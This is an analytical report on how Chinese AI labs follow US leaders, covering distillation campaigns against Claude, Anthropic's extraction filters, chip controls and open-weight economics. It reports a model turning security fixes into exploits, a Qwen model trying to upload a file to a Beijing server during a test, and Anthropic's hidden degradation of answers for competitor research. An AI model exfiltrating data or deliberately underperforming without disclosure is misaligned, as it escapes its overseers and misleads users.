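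Small differences in reliability matter more as tasks get longer. If a task has 32 steps that must all go right the first time, a model that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time will finish it about 72 per cent of the time. A model that succeeds at each step 97 per cent of the time will finish it only about 38 per cent of the time. Two models with similar scores on short questions can therefore differ greatly in how far a company could trust them to work alone.

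Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to summarizing the gap between open and closed models in a single number, because it hides which abilities the open models have matched. A follower could be level with the leader in coding but a year behind in the skills its armed forces need. The useful measure for a government is the lag in the applications it intends to pay for.

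The lag in months also doesn't show when an older model is good enough for a given task. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier, but Epoch reported in late October that it had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each release it attacked.

An older model may also be better value. On tasks that both models always solved in AISI's tests, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. A hospital or parts factory that doesn't need the best model could use the cheaper one far more often for the same money.

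Customers may not use a follower's model even if it is capable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although its release alarmed investors. UBTECH's robots are a counterexample, but the claim is a fair warning against judging a model's importance by the reaction to its launch. The researchers consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 good enough for many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its money.

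Chinese companies still earn little from AI at home. The Asia Society found that customers in China pay for video generation but spend little on text and general assistants, so labs increasingly depend on foreign customers for growth. Revenue understates use when good models are free, and some of the gains will appear inside factories without anyone buying a subscription. Even so, such weak sales would be surprising if China were on course to have AI agents in most of its companies by 2027.

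## What does a follower need from the leader?

Chinese laboratories can draw on other people's work by reading published research, hiring people who have worked in the United States, building on open-weight models, training on the outputs of the leaders' models, and using chips that American companies design. A leader can do little to stop others from learning what is possible. It has more control over its models and chips, and American companies and the US government are trying to restrict access to them.

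### Ideas and people

Sometimes a follower only needs to see that something works. In *The Imitation Trap*, an essay from AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, a source says DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet, and OpenAI could hardly have kept this secret while selling the product.

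Followers learn from one another as well. At the end of 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, proposed a method called Hyper-Connections, which widens the channel that carries information through a model's layers. ByteDance says the method made one type of model learn 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek developed it further and used it in its V4 model. This account comes from a December speech by Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on large models at ByteDance. The Chinese technology site IT之家 printed the speech in full in *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026).

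Some of China's leading AI figures, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, are researchers who returned from the United States. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, argues on ChinaTalk that they are exceptions. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their researchers have fewer chips for testing new ideas.

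The Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judging by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin. China therefore has plenty of talent, but the movement of researchers still helps the leader more than the follower. A smaller country with fewer researchers at home would probably be hurt more by this movement.

### Open models as a starting point

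An open-weight model spares a follower the cost of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama as the starting points for the small reasoning models that DeepSeek made in 2025.

Open models can also pass on skills that their developers copied from other developers' models. CNAS (2026) warned in June that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a gain from an American model, other Chinese developers can freely distil it from that developer's model. To prevent this, an American laboratory would have to keep every capable Chinese developer away from its models.

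### Why distillation is cheap

Distillation saves so much because it replaces a very expensive part of training. After pre-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. This stage, called post-training, increasingly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Qian cites, put post-training at about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024. It expected that share to reach 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67 per cent to 7.

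Learning by trial and error is inefficient when most trials fail. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 50 attempts, reinforcement learning spends 50 attempts on average for each success. A stronger model that solves the problem half the time needs only two attempts on average to produce a worked solution, and a weaker model can learn from each step of it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that Chinese developers were attracted by the chance to reuse the result of one expensive query, because a team can keep a good answer and train on it again.

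DeepSeek showed with its own models how well a small model can learn from a larger one's outputs. It trained its large R1 model by reinforcement learning, then trained much smaller models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had produced. One small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, the Hindustan Times reports.

DeepSeek also tried applying reinforcement learning directly to a small model. That model averaged 58.45 across several tests, while the distilled model averaged 71.55 (*Scale or Reason?*, 2025). The French company Mistral ran a similar comparison and found a much smaller advantage for distillation, 60.71 against 58.91. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) concludes that distillation is cheaper and more effective for small models.

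These experiments are only a partial guide to what happens between rivals. DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could collect as much of its reasoning as needed, while a laboratory copying a competitor has to get data from a company that doesn't want to supply it. The students were also much smaller than R1, and matching a frontier model takes far more data. DeepSeek also had to pay to train R1 first, so the largest savings go to a developer that uses someone else's model as the teacher.

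### How much do Chinese laboratories take?

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to improve their own models. In June it made a similar accusation against operators connected with Alibaba. SCSP, a Washington think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, compiles the figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

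| Chinese company | Claude exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | June 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |

In September Anthropic reported a much larger number, according to the Hindustan Times. It found that five Chinese firms had collected over 180 million messages from its models in five months, or about 1.2 million a day.

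SCSP cautions that these are Anthropic's own allegations, that nobody has verified them independently, and that the figures for each company cover different periods. The figures also leave out other companies' models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the examples it used for its small models, but OpenAI says that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models as well. According to TechInformed, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation too, in September.

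Distillation can also help a follower start catching up soon after the leader releases a model. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents and found evidence that doesn't depend on American companies. NDTV, which carried the report, describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Qwen further. Alibaba's researchers used OpenAI's models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A team from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan used an OpenAI model to teach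 a smaller model how to coordinate several AI agents. These projects are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes, but they show that Chinese researchers treat the practice as ordinary.

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said Chinese developers had been distilling American frontier models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, among others.

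### China's reply

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded the next day and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and the allegations groundless, and said China would take countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) reported the ministry's reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the Global Times, a state newspaper, and complained that the advisory gave no evidence. They added that the ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models.

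Chinese officials sounded a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told their American counterparts they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters.

China is right that distillation is normal. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and American laboratories routinely distil their large models into smaller ones. Reuters notes that it isn't illegal. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. China's claim that the accusations are groundless is harder to accept, since Chinese researchers have published papers describing how they trained on the outputs of American models.

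The claim that Beijing is behind the practice has weaker support. In the documents Reuters reviewed, including the eight ministries' plan for manufacturing, the government encourages distillation as a way to make small, cheap models for industry but doesn't tell companies to distil American models. According to one person familiar with the discussions, some Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

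### How much of the catching up does it explain?

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the lag could almost double without distillation. The Hindustan Times, which quotes him, puts the current lag at three to six months, so it could grow to nearly six to twelve. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

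As SCSP acknowledges, test scores can't show whether a model improved by learning from Claude or through better engineering. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, which suggests distillation. But they could also have learned to do so from text written by those systems, which is now common online.

Khan's figure is therefore an informed guess. Even if he is right, Chinese laboratories that gave up distillation would be at most a year behind, less than the one and a half to two years that Ding estimated in 2023. Distillation would then explain much of why China is so close, but China would still be in contention without it.

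In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. That is roughly double the lag Khan's estimate implies if only distillation ended, so much of the difference would have to come from chips or faster American progress. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason for caution about its estimate.

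### What happens when the leader cuts access

Anthropic has focused on protecting Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering, because distillers value this more than the final answers. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company limits how reasoning data moves between accounts, runs a filter that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans or restricts persistent offenders. Since 24 September it has also charged for some of the requests it blocks.

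On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that these methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens that distillers were extracting. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

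A cut of that size might still leave distillers with a useful number of messages. The September count implies an average of 36 million a month. If the cut applied equally to all of them, between 360,000 and 3.6 million a month would remain. DeepSeek's experiment used 800,000 examples, which would take about a week to collect at the higher rate and just over two months at the lower. The comparison is rough, because many messages are useless for training and a frontier model needs far more examples than a small one.

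Clubic's French report *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the result is based on Anthropic's internal evaluations. Anthropic also admits it doesn't know how long the defences will last. Followers keep the data they already have and can try other leaders' models, so any effect on Chinese capabilities would probably take months to appear.

The leader pays for these defences as well. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic might give up about 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, but some customers have had to change their software to fit the new restrictions.

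Anthropic has also tried to limit Claude's help with competitors' research. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted its June announcement that Claude Fable 5 would become less effective, without notice, when people used it to develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced hidden interventions of this kind. Honest customers might reasonably wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, and a state that depends on foreign models would have even more reason to.

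### ByteDance gives up distillation

In July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff at Seed, the company's AI research team, that ByteDance would not distill other companies' models to improve its own, even if that meant falling behind competitors. He said ByteDance should "sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals", according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*.

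Politics may also have influenced ByteDance's decision to avoid distillation. Hess (2026), in *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny*, linked the decision to fear of more attention from Washington. ByteDance had more reason than most companies to avoid a new dispute because of the long American fight over TikTok.

In his December speech, Zhu gave a technical explanation, arguing that distillation hides how good a laboratory's other work is. If a team adds a few trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data in post-training, its model improves quickly, and nobody can tell whether the pre-training was good. The team misses the feedback it needs to develop a complete method of its own. He also expected distillation to become less valuable as models do more of their thinking in internal numbers instead of readable words, leaving distillers less to copy.

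ByteDance employees see the refusal to distill as one reason its language models trail those of other Chinese laboratories, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI競爭白熱化！張一鳴喊「拒絕蒸餾」*, a Taiwanese report citing The Information. The argument inside Seed over distillation resumed whenever a Chinese competitor released a strong open model. This fits Khan's view that distillation matters a great deal. But ByteDance, unlike its rivals, also keeps almost all its models private, and its researchers have an obvious reason to prefer the distillation explanation to the possibility that others did better work.

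ByteDance can take the slower route because it earns money elsewhere. A start-up that depends on its latest model for income and investment may not be able to wait. Zhu admitted in December that the company still clearly trailed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it could suffer badly if its technology fell too far behind.

### The shortage of chips

A follower can't copy computing power. Each of the American technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, according to the Hindustan Times. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this doesn't make up for the chip shortage. Cheap power helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but the supply of good chips and memory still limits how much computing they can do.

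The shortage affects data as well. Zhu said the industry guesses that the leading American laboratories may now pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as much as Chinese companies use. At least half of those tokens may be synthetic, or written by models. He estimated that a developer might have to generate 1,000 trillion tokens to end up with 100 trillion good ones. A laboratory without enough chips to generate its own training data has a strong reason to take someone else's. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that the lack of chips and good data had led some laboratories to distil Claude rather than build their own infrastructure.

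A simplified example shows how much compute copying could save. Suppose a laboratory would need 100 units of compute to do everything itself, with 55 going to post-training, the share SemiAnalysis expected for American leaders. If distillation replaced four-fifths of that work, the laboratory would need only 11 units for post-training and 56 in total. If the leader blocked distillation, the laboratory would need all 100 again. Chip controls and restrictions on distillation therefore reinforce each other, because a follower that loses access to both chips and distillation needs nearly twice the compute when compute is hardest to get.

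Chinese developers have responded to the chip shortage partly by using their chips more efficiently. Zhu said that ByteDance's 2023 training system achieved more than 55 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed, over 1.3 times as much as the main open-source software of the time. Such gains are valuable but small compared with the shortage. A rival with ten times as many equally good chips would still have nearly eight times as much useful compute as a developer that made a 1.3-fold improvement.

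The shortage also makes Chinese models dependent on American hardware after training. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that Kimi K3 needs specialised chips, almost all of which come from American firms. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens for K3, more than Anthropic and OpenAI charged for some versions of their flagship models. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

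McGuire concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology. He argues that distillation covers only part of the training process, and that the United States should make the rest as hard as possible by cutting off chips. He favours strict controls, but ByteDance's experience partly supports his argument, since the company avoids distillation and still says it is short of compute.

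China's own chips could change this. Zhu said ByteDance had pre-trained the open models it released in 2025 on Chinese chips, and that the next generation might provide important support for much larger training runs. A follower that could train at that scale on its own chips would no longer need the leader's permission to grow, but it would still have to catch up with years of American investment.

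### Can a copier ever get ahead?

Many people in both the US and China think a follower can't overtake the leader by imitation alone. The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but can't pass it. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. Zhang reportedly told ByteDance's staff that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly allow a company to surpass the leader. DeepSeek's Liang warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it only imitated.

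This is true almost by definition for a laboratory that only copies, because it can't copy a skill that no other model has. But most followers also do research, which they can combine with copying. In an illustrative race on a scale of ability, the leader releases a model each round that is 6 points better than its last one. The follower then closes 60 per cent of the gap by copying and adds some gains of its own. After many rounds, the positions settle as follows.

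| Follower's own gains per round | After the follower's release | After the leader's next release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 points behind | 10 points behind |
| 1.2 | 2 points behind | 8 points behind |
| 2.4 | Level | 6 points behind |
| 3 | 1 point ahead | 5 points behind |
| 6 | 6 points ahead | Level |

A follower whose own research is half as productive as the leader's can take the lead for a short time after each release. Staying ahead is much harder, because the follower then has nothing left to copy and must match the leader's gains with its own research. It is therefore plausible that a follower doing much less original research than the leader will rarely stay ahead.

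The result also depends on whether copying helps or harms the follower's own research. A follower that distils should become more original over time if distillation frees chips for experiments, but less original if Zhu is right that distilled data hides which methods work. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle innovation.

The available cases are mixed on whether a follower can move beyond copying the leader. AI Under Heaven compares China with the Soviet Union, whose officials told engineers to copy a smuggled American chip exactly. But it also credits DeepSeek with original work on efficiency, so a laboratory that American officials accuse of copying has also developed methods worth adopting. Samsung went from buying chip designs to leading the world market, but it could buy the equipment it needed, and Chinese AI laboratories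 have much less freedom to do so.

Zhang and Liang want to reach the frontier, so they would see permanent second place as a failure. A government that cares mainly about diffusion could accept it, but would still need the leader to keep releasing models that others can learn from. American companies now have both a commercial and a political reason to stop releasing them.

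## What does a follower gain by giving its models away?

Chinese companies have published many of their best models for anyone to download, although training them was expensive. A company that does this gives up income and helps its competitors. It can still benefit if it sells something else that people need in order to use the model, or if the free model takes customers from a rival it couldn't beat on quality.

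### Cheap complements

The programmer Joel Spolsky explained the business logic in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002): "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A complement is a product that people usually buy together with another, such as petrol with a car. When the price of one falls, demand for the other rises. A company therefore gains if many competitors sell interchangeable versions of its product's complement, because competition pushes the complement's price down.

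Microsoft did this in the 1980s. It supplied the operating system for IBM's personal computer but kept the right to license it to other manufacturers. Hundreds of companies copied the computer and competed until they could hardly make a profit, while Microsoft sold an operating system for each machine.

An AI model can be a complement too. Suppose a factory will pay up to 100 for an automatic inspection system, and the licence for the AI model costs 40. The companies that supply the cameras, computing and installation can charge at most 60 between them. If an equally good model is free, they can charge up to 100, or lower the price and sell to factories that couldn't afford the system before. A country that makes the cameras and machines may gain more from this than it would have earned by licensing the model.

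A follower that publishes its weights also puts pressure on the leader's prices. Any company with enough chips can offer the published model to customers, so the model's price falls towards the cost of running it. Customers who don't need the best model switch to the published one, and the leader has to cut its own prices or lose their business.

Alibaba is well placed to profit from free models because it sells cloud computing and designs AI chips. A start-up that sells little besides its models is in a weaker position. Spolsky criticised Sun Microsystems for a similar mistake. Sun made its money by selling computers, but it paid for free software and promoted its Java technology, which let programs run on any company's computers.

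A company may also give a product away to prevent a monopoly. Netscape published the code of its web browser when Microsoft's browser was already free, and Spolsky suggested that it wanted to stop Microsoft from controlling the whole market. He admitted it was more likely that Netscape's managers didn't know what they were doing. Chinese AI companies may likewise have published their models for less strategic reasons than outsiders suppose.

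### The two loops

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that open models also help China improve its AI through two feedback loops. It is a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

In the digital loop, developers download a model, adapt it and publish their own versions. Laboratories learn from these versions and improve their models, which attracts more users. By the end of 2025, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. No Western family of models had as many. One of these, which ByteDance had adapted to caption videos, was the most downloaded model on the site late that year.

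In the physical loop, factories, logistics companies and robot makers use the models, and the data they collect help to make better ones. Luong cites a factory in Guangdong that used cameras and AI to improve its quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Systems like this can run on small models, so American chip controls, which are aimed mainly at frontier training, do little to slow them.

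Good evidence supports the digital loop, but the original developer may gain less from it than you would expect from the number of derived models. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't have to tell Alibaba anything, whereas OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT. Alibaba learns mostly from what other developers choose to publish.

The evidence for the physical loop is mostly examples. The loop also depends on factories sharing data they may prefer to keep. Luong quotes Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, who wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". Chinese law also limits the sharing of personal data. A government that wants the benefits of this loop would probably have to organise data collection as well as encourage companies to publish models.

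### Downloads, use and influence

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million downloads, and 69 per cent of the adapted models that developers published in February were based on it.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated software tests may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a large company may download a model once and use it for years. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. But Chinese models also lead in use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where their share of the text that open models processed rose from 2.8 to over 70 per cent in 14 months.

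Chinese companies have had less success with finished products. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American chatbots received 93 per cent of visits to the leading chatbot sites worldwide in August 2025. Few studies measure what open models contribute to the economy, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gain from diffusion goes to the country that published the model.

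A popular model could also give its country influence over technical standards. Luong warns that if developers around the world build on Chinese models, China will shape the design, data formats and security of their AI systems. Chinese models may also censor political topics, and developers could pass that censorship on to their customers.

This influence may not last, however, because developers change models easily. The web company Vercel's AI Gateway connects developers' applications to many models. Its data, reported in Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, suggest that a model's use halves within about six weeks of its peak. Six in ten teams that switched went to a different laboratory. Clubic points out that the gateway exists to make switching easy, so other customers are probably more loyal. Still, a country that wants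 lasting influence may need to control something harder to replace than a model, such as the chips or programming tools developers rely on.

### How much cheaper are the followers' models?

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90 per cent less than closed models of the same ability. More recent comparisons give different results. Prices in the table are per million tokens.

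| Date | Cheaper model | Compared with | Price difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Open models in general | Closed models of equal ability | 90 per cent | Demirer and colleagues |
| January 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, $1.20 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $4.81 | 75 per cent | Luong |
| October 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 per cent | Yeni Şafak |
| November 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, $4.50 for output | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 91 per cent | FourWeekMBA, cited by Stan |

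Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 are the fairest comparison, because both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index. The figure for Qwen4-Max overstates its value for money if Astra is a much better model. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on one coding test, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6, but was slightly ahead on another.

Prices per token can also mislead, because one model may use more tokens than another for the same work. Alibaba says the average cost of a task on its internal test fell from $4.43 with its previous flagship to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, partly because the new model uses fewer tokens.

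American companies have also cut their prices. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut Opus prices by 20 per cent in September. According to Morningstar, the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. Open models probably contributed, but the leaders also compete with one another, and better chips and software make models cheaper to run.

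Low prices alone don't win many customers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens routed through OpenRouter, found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. At that rate, a model at half the price would get only about 3 to 5 per cent more use. The study compares different models, and the cheaper ones are often weaker, so it can't show what would happen if one company cut the price of one model. But it suggests that a follower has to offer more than a discount.

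### Have open models hurt the leaders' income?

Anthropic is a good test, because it earns nearly all its money from its models and has no large advertising or cloud business to fall back on. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies publish before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025.

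Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, but its quarterly growth fell from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition from OpenAI and a weak run of Anthropic's own models. If he is right, competition from another leader slowed Anthropic's growth more than competition from any follower did.

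Spending on Vercel's gateway helps explain how open models could spread so quickly while Anthropic kept growing. In August 2026 open-weight models processed 56 per cent of the gateway's tokens, up from 13 per cent in April, but received only 14 per cent of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Customers spent about eight times as much per token on closed models, and 64 per cent of all spending went to Anthropic. They seem to have used open models for large amounts of cheap work and kept paying the leaders for difficult tasks.

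A year earlier, closed models took an even larger share of the money. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that they handled about 80 per cent of use and earned about 96 per cent of revenue, as reported in ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*. Their data covered OpenRouter from May to September 2025, and MIT Sloan notes that OpenRouter handles only about 1 per cent of global spending on running models. The two services have different customers, but together the figures suggest that open models' share of the money has grown from a very low level.

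More recent data look worse for Anthropic. Clubic reports that the company's share of spending on the gateway had halved since December, to about 32 per cent, while OpenAI's had risen from about 9 to 15 per cent. More than half of the money was therefore going to other companies, some of it perhaps for other closed models, such as Google's. Anthropic's 32 per cent is hard to reconcile with its 64 per cent in August. Either it lost half its share within a few months, or Vercel changed what it counts.

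So open models haven't stopped the leaders' income from growing, though it might have grown faster without them. Anthropic earned more than 80 per cent of its revenue last quarter from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. Since open models trail by about four months on average, Anthropic can earn much of a model's income before a free model matches it. If the lag fell to a month, Anthropic would have far less time to do this.

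Falling prices would be especially dangerous for companies with large fixed costs. Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026, or about six years at the third-quarter rate.

If a follower's free models cut the leaders' income so much that the leaders could no longer afford to train new models, the follower would have less to copy. It gains most when its free models keep prices low but the leaders still earn enough to pay for the next advance.

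### Reasons to stop

Publishing a model makes it hard to recover the cost of training. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* explains that closed developers charge for tokens, subscriptions and customisation. The developer of an open model can charge for these too, but it competes with companies that didn't pay for the training. If a model cost $60 million to train and its developer expects to sell 100 trillion tokens, it has to charge 60 cents per million tokens above the cost of running the model to break even. Another company can offer the same model without the extra 60 cents.

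Alibaba has looked for a way around this problem. In August it was reportedly planning to demand a share of revenue from large commercial users of its next open-weight model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). The revenue share would bring in some money but make the model less attractive to the companies best able to spread it.

Open release also helps the follower's rivals. DeepSeek and ByteDance have both built on Alibaba's Qwen models, and the American company Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. A government may welcome this sharing among its own companies, because it saves them the cost of duplicating one another's work, but it can't limit the benefit to its own country.

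The most serious problem is that nobody can recall a published model. If a company finds criminals using a model it hosts to break into computers, it can change the model or switch it off. Once the weights are public, people can keep using their copies. They can also train the model further, which might restore abilities the developer tried to remove. GLM-5.3, the open model that turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, will remain available to anyone who has downloaded it.

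Stan reports that in October the Canadian AI company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. A foreign government would have reason to hesitate before building on Chinese models, even if the cause turned out to be an innocent mistake.

On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept its weights private, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba had kept training data that teach a model to find and repair software flaws, but removed data meant to make it better at attacks. Tencent and Moonshot had also tightened their security measures, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

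Alibaba may have kept the model private for commercial reasons as well. A company well behind the frontier has little to sell, so it loses little by giving its models away, but one that believes it can compete with Anthropic has more to lose. If other followers reason the same way, they will publish fewer of their best models as they approach the frontier. States that depend on downloading those models would then lose access to them, even if no government restricts them.

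Alibaba has said it will publish smaller versions of Qwen4. It can probably keep much of its popularity that way, since small models account for most downloads. A government that wants its companies to publish their largest models too may have to pay them. Luong reports that local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have already invested millions in open-source AI.

### American open models

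After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, American companies began to publish more of their own models. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Lambert and Brand found that six months after release, the larger gpt-oss model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age.

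In March 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia released Nemotron 3, an open-weight model designed to run on its own hardware. This is the clearest American example of Spolsky's logic, since Nvidia sells more chips when good models are free. Yet Nvidia, IBM and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI had together reached only about 54 million downloads by then, less than 6 per cent of Qwen's total.

Meta became less open for a time. After publishing its Llama models for years, it held back the most powerful version of Llama 4 in 2025. By the end of that year it was reportedly planning a closed successor, partly because Chinese laboratories, particularly DeepSeek, had used Llama to speed up their own work.

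## How do leaders react when a follower nearly catches up?

Meta's retreat from open models is a small example of a leader reacting to a follower. Leaders can also spend more to stay ahead, cut off the follower's chips and models, help their own economies use AI faster, or negotiate. American companies and officials have done some of each since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. But several of these decisions were already being prepared before R1, and others had domestic causes, so their timing alone doesn't show that China's success prompted them.

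### The shock of DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

The figure that caused the most alarm, a training cost of about $5.6 million, was for V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek published it in December 2024, multiplying the 2.8 million chip-hours of V3's final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The figure left out salaries, failed experiments and the price of buying the chips, so comparing it with an American laboratory's whole budget was misleading. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $294,000.

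On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, which cut its market value by almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. They soon changed their minds, and the shares reached a new record in June.

Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Altman called it impressive, said OpenAI would deliver much better models and promised to bring some releases forward. David Sacks argued that R1 proved Trump right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had held American companies back. But as Transformer points out, Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using the model to defend a decision Trump had already made.

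### Did R1 show that chip controls had failed?
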